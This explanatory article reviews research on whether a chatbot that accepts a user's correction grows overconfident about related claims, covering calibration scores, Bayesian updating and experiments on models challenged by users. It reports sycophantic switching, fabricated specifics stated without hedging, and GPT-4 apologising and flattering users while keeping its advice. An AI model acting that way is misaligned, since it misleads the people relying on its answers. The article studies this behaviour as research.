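# Does accepting a user's correction make language models overconfident about related claims?

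## What exactly is the worry, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and hold conversations. These models get facts wrong, frequently in fluent and assured prose, so users correct them. Often the model adopts the user's version, and the conversation moves to a related point. The question is whether conceding makes the model hedge less and invent more about that related point than it would have done anyway.

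Harnley Bridge is an invented example of a crossing on a minor road. A user asks when it opened, and the model answers 1931. The user replies that it opened in 1934, and the model apologises and agrees. The user then asks who designed the bridge and what it cost. A careful reply would keep the new date, state that the model has no reliable information about the designer or the cost, and perhaps suggest the county archive. An overconfident reply would state that the county engineer, Thomas Ellery, designed the bridge and that it cost £48,000. Nothing supports either detail, since the user supplied only a date.

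An *accepted correction* is a turn in which the user says one of the model's claims is wrong and the model agrees and adopts the user's version, as in the exchange about the date. The term applies whether or not the user is right. *Neighbouring claims*, such as those about the designer and the cost, are claims on the same subject that the correction neither states nor settles. The *carry-over effect* is the change in overconfidence on neighbouring claims that an accepted correction causes, compared with the same conversation without the correction.

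That comparison matters because a model might well have produced Thomas Ellery without any correction. Models are already badly overconfident about obscure facts. In *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) cites an evaluation of five open-weight models in which 77.4% of the wrong answers contained no hedging.

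### What the model reads, and what its training rewards

A model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns. At every turn, the software gives it the whole conversation so far as one text, which the model continues. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this input as every earlier user message paired with the model's reply, followed by the newest message. So the correction to 1934 can influence the answer about the designer only because it is part of the input, and it doesn't change the model's stored knowledge.

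The model's own apology is also just more text in its input. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish words they wrote from words someone else supplied. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested a similar ability in six models. Each model read some complete word pairs and wrote the second word of others, then had to identify the source of each second word. When the question came straight after the pair, the models recognised their own words every time. When it came after a whole block of pairs, they recognised 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones. This is convenient for experimenters, who can write the earlier turns themselves. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs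 in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave their models fixed dialogues as prompt text.

Preference training is the stage that most shapes how a chat model responds to being told it is wrong. After the model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate those choices. Developers then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher. This process rewards predicted approval, as Sadi and colleagues note, and people may not always approve of the most accurate reply. If raters like being agreed with, the training encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy.

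Preference training can also distort the model's probabilities. In a quick test, Kadavath and colleagues found that a preference-trained model looked very poorly calibrated. This didn't surprise them, because such training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Rescaling all the probabilities in the same way largely fixed the problem on several tests, so at least in that 2022 model, much of the information about uncertainty had survived.

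### Hedging, confidence and fabrication

The overconfident reply about Harnley Bridge combines less hedging, higher measured confidence and more fabrication, but any of these can change without the others.

Hedges are phrases such as "I think", "possibly" and "I am not sure". A model could drop them after a correction because the conversation has become brisk, with no change in how firmly it favours one answer over another. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) shows one way to score this mismatch. It measures the "decisiveness" of a claim by assigning each hedge a range of probabilities, taken from studies of how people interpret such phrases. It then samples many answers to the same question and counts how often they don't contradict the claim. If a model names Ellery without hedging but half of its other samples name somebody else, its wording is firmer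 than its behaviour warrants. More hedging isn't always better, because a model that hedges everything equally gives the reader no signal, as Yona, Geva and Matias observe in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

Fabrication means stating as fact a specific claim that nothing in training or the conversation supports. A reply could go from one invented detail to four (designer, cost, contractor, opening ceremony) while the average confidence per claim stayed the same. Confidence could also rise without fabrication, if the model had learned the designer's name and became surer of it.

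In the word-pair experiment, errors and confidence moved in opposite directions. When Ranjan and colleagues gave their models corrective feedback after each answer, the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by about 14%, while the odds of misreproducing a supplied word rose 3.7-fold. This kind of error differs from inventing an engineer, but researchers who recorded only confidence would have concluded that feedback made these models more cautious.

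### Calibration, and why one number isn't enough

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the claims it holds at 70%, about 70% are true. *Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. The most common summary score is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

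$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $n_m$ the number in group $m$.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about minor bridges. It gets four of the five easier questions right (80%) and three of the five harder ones (60%), for an overall accuracy of 70%. We can hold those answers fixed and vary only the model's confidence in them.

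| Case | Confidence, easier five | Confidence, harder five | Mean confidence | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too timid | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Too sure | 100% | 80% | 90% | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Mixed | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |

In the timid case the gaps are |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2 and |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. The too-sure case has gaps of the same size in the other direction, so its ECE is also 0.20. If the timid row described the model without a correction and the too-sure row described it after one, its confidence would have risen by 40 points on every answer, an enormous carry-over effect, but the ECE would be the same.

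For this reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report overconfidence separately in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. A signed version of ECE also shows the direction of the error, but gaps of opposite sign can cancel, as they do in the mixed row. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore recommends reading the signed score alongside the ordinary one. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the cancellation by splitting the total error into overconfident and underconfident parts.

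The problem also occurs in conversations with simulated users. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used them to press a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to accept a wrong answer. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, which looks like an improvement. But mean confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44. The model was about as underconfident as before, and its answers were less accurate.

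A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it put 70% on all ten bridge answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not show which three were wrong. Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

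Overconfidence also depends on how hard the question is. Across eleven models, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but the models were overconfident mostly on hard questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence and had a 9.6% chance of being right. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. Who designed a minor bridge is probably a harder question than when it opened, so a model may look more overconfident after the correction merely because the next question is harder.

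### Four ways to read a model's confidence

All of these scores need a confidence figure to work with, and researchers commonly get one in four ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The probability or rating it gives in words is called its *stated confidence*. This method works on any chat model, including those whose internals outsiders can't access. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right, so their stated confidence has almost no room to rise after a correction. Stated confidence may also reflect commitment to an answer more than its correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and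 rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give that answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. If a concession makes a model readier to commit to a designer's name, its stated confidence could go up for that reason alone.

*Sequence likelihood* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its own answer, with a geometric mean to adjust for length. An answer in three pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. This requires no extra question, but the experimenter needs access to those probabilities. The score also mixes doubt about wording with doubt about fact. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability among them, so a model that is certain of the city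 can still give each phrasing a modest score. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a score based on raw wording separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.69. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning before scoring raised that to 0.79.

To measure *P(True)*, the experimenter shows the model the question again with its proposed answer, offers the options "True" and "False", and reads off the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method and found it fairly well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and the probability was typically near 50%. Models also tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes those answers harder for them to judge than somebody else's.

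A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, not its words, to estimate something such as how likely the current answer is to be correct. To train one, researchers need access to the model's internals and questions whose answers they know. Probes can be better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the stated probability, although both were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Because the internal signal and the stated number often diverge, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reading the signal and steering the model's output to match it.

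Probes often don't transfer to new tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on one task generally failed on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found probes that transferred well between several kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods. This failure matters here because a model that has just accepted a correction may have done so sycophantically, and a probe trained on ordinary trivia could give a wrong reading of its state.

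Tran found that these measures can give conflicting results on the same transcript after a user pushes back, so anyone who claims that corrections raise "confidence" needs to specify which measure they mean.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured how accepting a user's correction on one claim changes a model's confidence in a related claim, using the same conversation without the correction as a baseline.

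In the closest experiment, Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. If anything, this is evidence against the worry, though nearly half of the repaired answers still went wrong later. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, with no detectable difference between the two. The experimenters edited the answers directly, so the model was not conceding to a user's objection, and they counted errors without measuring confidence.

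The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes in three kinds. Some studies track a model's confidence in the disputed answer itself after a user gives feedback. Others supply one true fact and measure how confident the model becomes in the next step. A third group compares error rates early and late in a conversation, with or without a correction.

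## How should a correction change confidence in related claims?

A model can be right to grow more confident in a related claim after a correction, because the new fact sometimes supports that claim. To call the model overconfident, we need to know how confident it should have been. The usual standard is Bayesian, which treats confidence as a probability and revises it according to how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) use this standard to judge how well language models absorb new facts.

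A true correction is evidence about the model's own reliability, and possibly about the next claim or other claims that the user left uncorrected. Some of this evidence can raise confidence in a related claim while some lowers it, so it helps to quantify each piece.

### What one error reveals about reliability

Suppose a model's estimated accuracy on minor bridges is 80%, but that estimate is uncertain. Statisticians often represent this kind of uncertainty with a beta distribution. Beta(8, 2) has a mean of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80 and is about as firm as an estimate based on ten past answers, eight right and two wrong. A user then shows that the model gave the wrong opening date for Harnley Bridge. This adds one wrong answer to the count, so the distribution becomes Beta(8, 3), with a mean of 8/11, or about 0.73. Without other relevant information, the model's confidence in a new claim about the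 bridge should fall from 80% to about 73%.

The drop comes from assuming that all claims about the bridge share one unknown success rate. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, proves that such observations are never negatively correlated if their order doesn't matter and the series could go on indefinitely. Under those conditions, an error is never a reason to be more confident in the next claim. For a Beta(*a*, *b*) belief, the correlation is 1/(1 + *a* + *b*), which is 1/11 here. The drop after one error is the mean times the correlation, or 0.80 × 1/11 ≈ 0.07.

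The size of the drop therefore depends on what the model believed beforehand, as four starting points show.

| Starting belief about the success rate | Confidence before | Confidence after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Beta(80, 20), the same mean but much firmer | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 80% chance of a familiar subject (90% right), 20% chance of an unfamiliar one (40% right) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
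| Beta(2, 8), a subject the model already expects to get wrong | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the third row, the error makes it much more likely that the model has strayed into a subject it hardly knows. Real models may be somewhat like this. In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge true statements from five knowledge graphs, which are databases that link people, places and things. They scored each entity by the share of statements about it that the model accepted as true. Directly linked entities had more similar scores than entities picked at random. In one graph, a group of countries scored high throughout, while a group of historical football events and players scored low. Ignorance therefore seems to cluster, which makes one error stronger evidence about what the model knows of related entities. The evidence is indirect, though.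 A model that answered "True" to everything would get a perfect score, and the study compares different entities, whereas the date and the designer are facts about the same bridge.

Philosophers call evidence about one's own reliability *higher-order evidence*. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot named Aisha who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, but many philosophers think Aisha should become less confident anyway. Some add that she shouldn't use the suspect calculation to argue that hypoxia hasn't impaired her reasoning.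 By the same reasoning, a model's continued confidence about the designer is no reason to disregard its error about the date.

Some philosophers disagree. "Steadfast" philosophers think Aisha should keep her confidence if her calculation was sound. "Level-splitters" think she should keep believing that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports it. Both views are most plausible when the original evidence is still available and still proves the conclusion, as Aisha's gauges and charts might. A model that recalls a designer's name from training usually has no such evidence to recheck. Its confidence in the name is most of the evidence it has, and the error is a reason to trust that confidence less.

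The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush offers one precise way to make the adjustment. Her rule, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, is that if claims you hold with confidence *x* turn out true with probability *y*, your confidence should be *y*. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% should report 60%. The original confidence still matters, because claims held at 90% and claims held at 50% can turn out true at different rates. By this rule, the badly overconfident models in the *MSQA* benchmark should have lowered their confidence by far more than seven points before any user corrected them.

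### When the new fact bears on the next claim

Hase and colleagues describe a correction that should raise confidence. An athlete who plays "forward" could be a footballer or a basketball player. If we learn that the position is striker, football becomes more likely, although field hockey remains possible.

Correcting the date of Harnley Bridge could likewise change a model's confidence about who opened it. Suppose Holt chaired the county council until 1932 and Marsh from 1933, and the serving chair opened nine out of ten new bridges in the county. Before the correction, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 1931 and 0.2 to 1934. Its confidence that Marsh opened the bridge should be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and its confidence that Holt did should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Once it learns for certain that the year was 1934, its confidence in Marsh should rise to 0.90. If it had already told the user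 that Holt opened the bridge, it should now withdraw that answer, even though the user never mentioned him.

The date has no comparable connection to the cost of £48,000. Knowing the year might narrow the plausible range a little, since prices change, but it can't support an exact figure. Other claims follow logically from the correction. For example, if the bridge closed in 1984, it was open for 50 years, not 53. The correction settles that claim, so it doesn't count as a neighbouring claim.

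Hase and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on a large scale. They built an artificial world in which, for example, a person's school affects their likely occupation, and trained a small language model on sentences about it. They then changed single facts in the model and compared its other answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When the change should have altered a related answer, the model's answer was right only 1% of the time. The experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to a correction in conversation.

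The researchers could compute the right answer in that world because they had written its rules, but in the real world this is often impossible. Hase and colleagues point out that if we learn a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of whether it is venomous, but even experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Careful reasoners with different background beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same fact. An experimenter can therefore most safely call a rise in confidence excessive for claims like the cost of the bridge, about which the correction gives almost no evidence.

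### What the user's silence is worth

Suppose the model's first reply also mentioned that the bridge crosses the River Wend. The user corrected the date and left the river alone. That silence is some evidence that the river is right. Say this user would object to a wrong river half of the time and never objects to a right one. Starting from the 0.727 that remained after the error about the date, confidence in the river becomes:

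$$\frac{0.727}{0.727 + 0.273 \times 0.5} \approx 0.84$$

This is higher than the model's initial 0.80, so a correction can justify more confidence in another claim the model has already made. The result depends heavily on how attentive the user is. If the user had a 10% chance of catching a wrong river, confidence would be only 0.75, while a 90% chance would bring it to 0.96.

Silence is informative only when someone who knew better would probably have spoken. Econlib's *silent signals* (2006) illustrates this with exams. A question left blank suggests that the student doesn't know the answer, but a maths paper that never mentions Tolstoy doesn't suggest that the student hasn't heard of him, because mentioning him would have wasted time and earned no marks. Likewise, a user who only needs the date for a caption may notice that the river is wrong and not mention it.

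But the model hasn't named the designer yet, so the user had no chance to object to that answer. The user's silence was equally likely whether the coming answer is right or wrong, so it provides no direct evidence and the probability stays at 0.727.

If the claim about the river is probably right, the model is probably a little more reliable about this bridge than the wrong date suggested. Under the same assumptions, this indirect effect raises confidence in a new claim slightly, from 0.727 to 0.737. If the user had corrected one claim out of ten and passed over the other nine, confidence in an eleventh would be back at about 0.80, roughly where it started. The correction still lowers confidence, which would have been higher if the same user had let all ten claims pass.

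### When the user may be wrong

Users sometimes "correct" claims that were right. Suppose this user objects to half of the model's wrong dates and to 5% of its right ones. The model was 80% sure of 1931, so the two ways an objection could arise have these probabilities:

- The model is wrong and the user objects: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- The model is right and the user objects anyway: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

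After the objection, the chance that the model was wrong is 0.10/0.14, or about 71%. Its confidence in a new claim should fall to 0.75, a smaller drop than if the error were certain. If the user objected to right and wrong dates equally often, the objection would give the model no information, and its confidence in new claims should stay at 0.80.

Doubt about the user's correction should also carry over to whatever the model infers from it. If there is a 71% chance that the bridge opened in 1934, and a 90% chance that Marsh opened it given that date, confidence that Marsh opened it should be 0.71 × 0.9, or about 0.64. A model that accepts the date and then treats it as certain would report 0.90, an error that is easy to miss because each step looks reasonable.

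In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time. Whether the user turns out to be right therefore doesn't settle whether the model updated properly. A model may have reasoned well if it accepted a false date from a user who quoted the county archive, while accepting a bare assertion it had good reason to doubt may be bad reasoning even if the date is true.

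Models give some weight to who is speaking. When Shapira and colleagues attributed a wrong answer to a source and varied the source's stated record of accuracy, models followed the answer more often as the record improved. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found that models also yielded more readily to users who seemed expert. But both results concern the disputed answer, and neither shows whether a model that accepts a correction still reflects its remaining doubt in its answer to the next question.

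A model's agreement with a correction adds nothing to the evidence for it. Suppose a user corrects the date of a bridge to 1934. If the model would have accepted 1935 or 1936 just as readily, its agreement provides no information about the bridge. When a model accepts a correction only because the user offered it, its confidence in related claims, such as the designer's name, should not change.

### Which rises in confidence are warranted?

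When a correction has no particular bearing on a new, related claim, the model's confidence in that claim should usually stay the same or fall slightly. The fall will often be too small to change the model's wording, since few speakers would choose different words for 80% and 73%. A well-calibrated model therefore need not start hedging everything after one mistake, but it has no reason to hedge less.

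This rule has exceptions besides the ones involving Marsh and the river. A correction may clear up confusion about the subject. If the user explains that the question was about Harnley Viaduct, a famous structure that the model can describe accurately, the model may justifiably be more confident in its next answer. But if the user points out that the model has been describing a bridge in another county, its confidence in nearly all its earlier claims should fall.

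Confidence can also rise when the model knows how many errors it has made. If a reliable source says that exactly two of the model's ten claims are wrong, each claim starts with an 80% chance of being right. Once the user identifies one error, only one remains among the other nine claims, so each of those is now 89% likely to be right. O'Neill's result doesn't apply here because the series can't go on indefinitely. Roush's rule also allows confidence to rise when a model learns that it has been systematically underconfident, although being told of a mistake usually suggests the opposite.

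A simple counting error could cause an unwarranted rise in confidence. After the exchange about the date, the conversation contains a correct fact about Harnley Bridge in the model's own words. If the model counted that fact as its own success, its belief would move from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(9, 2), and its confidence in the next claim would rise to 0.82 when it should have fallen to 0.73. The user supplied the date, so it isn't evidence that the model's own knowledge is reliable.

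Measuring accuracy over many conversations can distinguish the two kinds of rise in confidence. If a model moves to 90% in conversations like the one about Marsh, it should be right about nine times out of ten, so its overconfidence doesn't increase. If it moves to 90% on the cost of the bridge, its confidence rises with no gain in accuracy.

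## What happens to the corrected answer and the model's confidence in it?

A correction first affects the claim in dispute. When the user corrects the date of Harnley Bridge from 1931 to 1934, the model may or may not switch. If it does, it may be more or less sure of the new date than it was of the old one, and it may abandon the new date a few turns later. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but their follow-up questions are always about the disputed claim, which is like asking again about the bridge's date but never about its designer. The user has given evidence only about the date, so the model's confidence in the two claims could easily move in different directions.

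### When models concede

Some models hardly ever concede when a user challenges their answer, while others concede to almost any challenge. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths word problems, roughly half of which had no solution. They then challenged every answer in three ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by asking whether the model's specific answer was correct, and by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it wasn't the right answer to any solvable problem.

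On those solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers and about 72% of its wrong ones, and it rarely replaced a wrong answer with a right one. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers but abandoned 31% to 43% of its right ones. Since 95% of its answers were initially right, it lost around ten right answers for every wrong one it corrected.

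The form of the challenge mattered most for Mistral-7B. It kept 92% of its right answers when the user questioned the specific answer, but only 63% when the user suggested the answer was 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers on solvable problems, yet it answered 36 to 1,127 of the unsolvable ones. An unsolvable problem resembles the question of who designed Harnley Bridge, because in both cases the model has little basis for rejecting a suggestion. However, no user in this experiment supplied the right answer, so the experiment can't show how the models treat true corrections.

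In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. Each model first chose between a wrong answer and "None of the above". If it correctly chose "None of the above", the user proposed another option, which could be right or wrong, and asked whether the model would keep its answer or switch. This shows whether a model can tell good suggestions from bad ones, although the suggestions aren't corrections, because the model hadn't yet made a claim.

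Guo and colleagues emphasise "blind switching", in which a model adopts right and wrong suggestions at nearly equal rates. Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did this on all three question sets, adopting both kinds 47% to 53% of the time. Those rates could come from deference to the user or from choosing at random between "stick" and "switch". Most models did better. On average, they adopted 66% to 71% of right suggestions and 36% to 48% of wrong ones, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 did best, adopting 93% of right suggestions and 4% of wrong ones on questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. On harder cases from medical journals, it still adopted 93% of right suggestions, but also 20% of wrong ones.

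When the user proposed one wrong alternative after another on the journal cases, GPT-5.2 kept a correct answer to the end 76% of the time, but kept a correct abstention ("None of the above") only 49% of the time.

A model can apologise without changing its answer. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, sending it 4,339 prompts in all. When they questioned its advice, it first produced more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but it kept its original recommendation. Walsh describes this "persuasion bombing" in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* for the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Axios reports it in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently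 than ever*.

In that study, GPT-4 could write "You are correct in your assessment" to a user without changing its position. That doesn't count as an accepted correction, because the model never adopts the user's version. An experimenter who counted concessions by searching for apologies would get the wrong number.

The online-learning specialist Stephen Downes objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4's defense of its answer may have been reasonable. Axios also mentions the opposite experience, in which a chatbot readily admits a mistake and then makes another. This sounds like the carry-over effect, but it's an anecdote, and the second error might have occurred without the correction.

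### A stated answer moves the model more than an accusation

A user who writes "No, it opened in 1934" both tells the model it is wrong and gives it a replacement answer. To separate the two, Tran first had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, and then continued the same conversations with different second messages. The model had initially answered 119 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

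| User's second message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Calls the answer wrong, offers no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer, with no accusation | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Calls the answer wrong and states the right one | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer, with no accusation | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
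| Challenges the answer and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors, and adding an accusation raised this only to 65. The accusation alone led the model to correct 12 errors but abandon 71 right answers. Accusing the model may have made it less likely to accept false suggestions. It abandoned 77 right answers when the user simply stated a wrong one, but only 30 when the user also accused it.

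The automatic scoring marked 15 answers right at first but wrong after the user supplied the right answer. Tran attributes at least 80% of these apparent losses to the scoring, which didn't recognise every acceptable wording.

The phrasing made little difference, but whether the user gave the right answer mattered a lot. When the user wrote "I think it's" followed by the right answer, the model went from wrong to right on 29.5% of all questions, compared with 4.5% when the user wrote only "I think you might be off". For every model on which Tran ran the full experiment, giving it the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again.

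If a user only writes "that's wrong", the model has no proposed answer to accept, and its next answer may be a new guess. Experiments with such messages measure the effects of challenges, which can be quite different from the effects of accepted corrections.

### Confidence after a true correction

If users are usually right, a model that adopts a correction should be fairly sure of its new answer. When the user called Qwen2.5-7B's answer wrong and gave the right one, the model's accuracy rose from 0.595 to 0.845, but the change in its confidence depended on the measure. Stated confidence fell by 0.15, sequence likelihood rose by 0.09, and P(True) barely changed.

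Any second turn might produce some of these changes, so it helps to compare them with what happened when the user merely asked again.

| Measure of confidence | Change after asking again | Change after a true correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Probe | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.02 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

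Asking the model again raised likelihood even more than correcting it did (middle column), so the rise after a correction doesn't show that the correction made the model more confident. The comparison is imperfect because a model that answers again mostly repeats its earlier words, and repetition makes words more probable.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence started at only about 0.28 and must have fallen to around 0.13 after the correction, even though 84.5% of its answers were now right. By this measure, the correction left the model underconfident by about 70 percentage points. But the fall seems specific to Qwen2.5-7B, since the stated confidence of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose after all four of Tran's main follow-ups, including the true correction.

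The average for P(True) combines a rise of 0.15 on answers that the correction repaired with a fall of 0.41 on those that the scoring marked as newly wrong. False corrections had a much larger effect. When the user challenged the model and stated a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 where the model gave up a right answer. In those cases, the model gave a false answer but assigned very little probability to "True" when the experimenter asked about it.

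The probe is harder to interpret. Tran trained it to recognise right answers in the first turn and then left it unchanged. Its reading rose when the model switched to a right answer, but also when the model kept a wrong one. The reading may therefore reflect how stable the model's current answer is, whether right or wrong. When Tran tested the probe on questions it hadn't seen in training, this pattern held only for Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, Llama-3-8B.

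### Confidence after persuasion

The most direct evidence of overconfidence after a challenge comes from Zhang and colleagues. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), and Natural Questions (real Google searches) and put them to Llama-3.1-8B. They replied to each answer with one of eight persuasive messages and used sequence likelihood to measure the model's confidence before and after.

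Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 20.0 percentage points on TriviaQA, 14.2 on SciQ and 10.3 on Natural Questions. The researchers' plots of confidence against accuracy show that the shift was towards overconfidence. Many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Among the conversations in which confidence increased, 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one, so a rise in confidence was a poor sign that the new answer was better.

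This is weaker evidence about corrections than it looks, because seven of the eight messages name no alternative answer. Tran's results suggest that messages such as "Are you certain about that?" and "That doesn't sound right to me" will mostly lower a model's confidence. The study also has no condition in which the user neutrally asks again, which alone raised likelihood by 0.14 in Tran's experiment on a different model.

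Zhang and colleagues also scored the model's confidence in each second-turn answer as a reply to the original question alone, without the rest of the conversation. On TriviaQA, including the conversation raised the ECE from about 8 points to 26 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 25 to 33 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 10 to 15 for Gemma2-9B. The answers were equally accurate in both calculations, so the conversation must have distorted the confidence scores. The researchers then trained a separate probe to estimate confidence at each turn.

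### Why two studies disagree about stated confidence

Tran pressed Qwen2.5-7B to change its answers to TriviaQA questions, as did Zhang and colleagues. After persuasion, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 in Tran's experiment but rose from 0.44 to 0.58 in Zhang and colleagues'. The ECE of its sequence likelihood rose in both experiments.

The likely explanation is that the model was overconfident in one experiment and underconfident in the other. In Tran's, the model's average confidence was 0.31 below its accuracy before persuasion and 0.34 below it afterwards. From this gap and the ECE, we can work out how much underconfidence and overconfidence each contributed, because the two contributions add up to the ECE and their difference is the gap:

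- Before persuasion, underconfidence contributed about 0.40 and overconfidence about 0.09.
- After persuasion, underconfidence contributed about 0.36 and overconfidence about 0.02.

Overconfidence and underconfidence both shrank. The model's stated confidence was now low for almost every answer, so few overconfident answers remained. Since confidence can't fall below zero, underconfidence can't exceed accuracy, which had also fallen.

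Zhang and colleagues report the size of this gap but not its direction. An ECE of 0.58 can hardly come from underconfidence alone, since at least 58% of the answers would then have to be right after persuasion. A simple calculation suggests overconfidence instead. If the model claimed 100% confidence in every answer and had the accuracy that Tran measured, its ECE would equal its error rate, which was 0.41 before persuasion and 0.56 afterwards. These values are close to the 0.44 and 0.58 that Zhang and colleagues found.

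If this is right, the model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment became more overconfident because its answers were more often wrong while its stated confidence barely changed. A correction could also make the model more overconfident about a neighbouring claim by making its next answer less accurate, even if it stated no more confidence than before.

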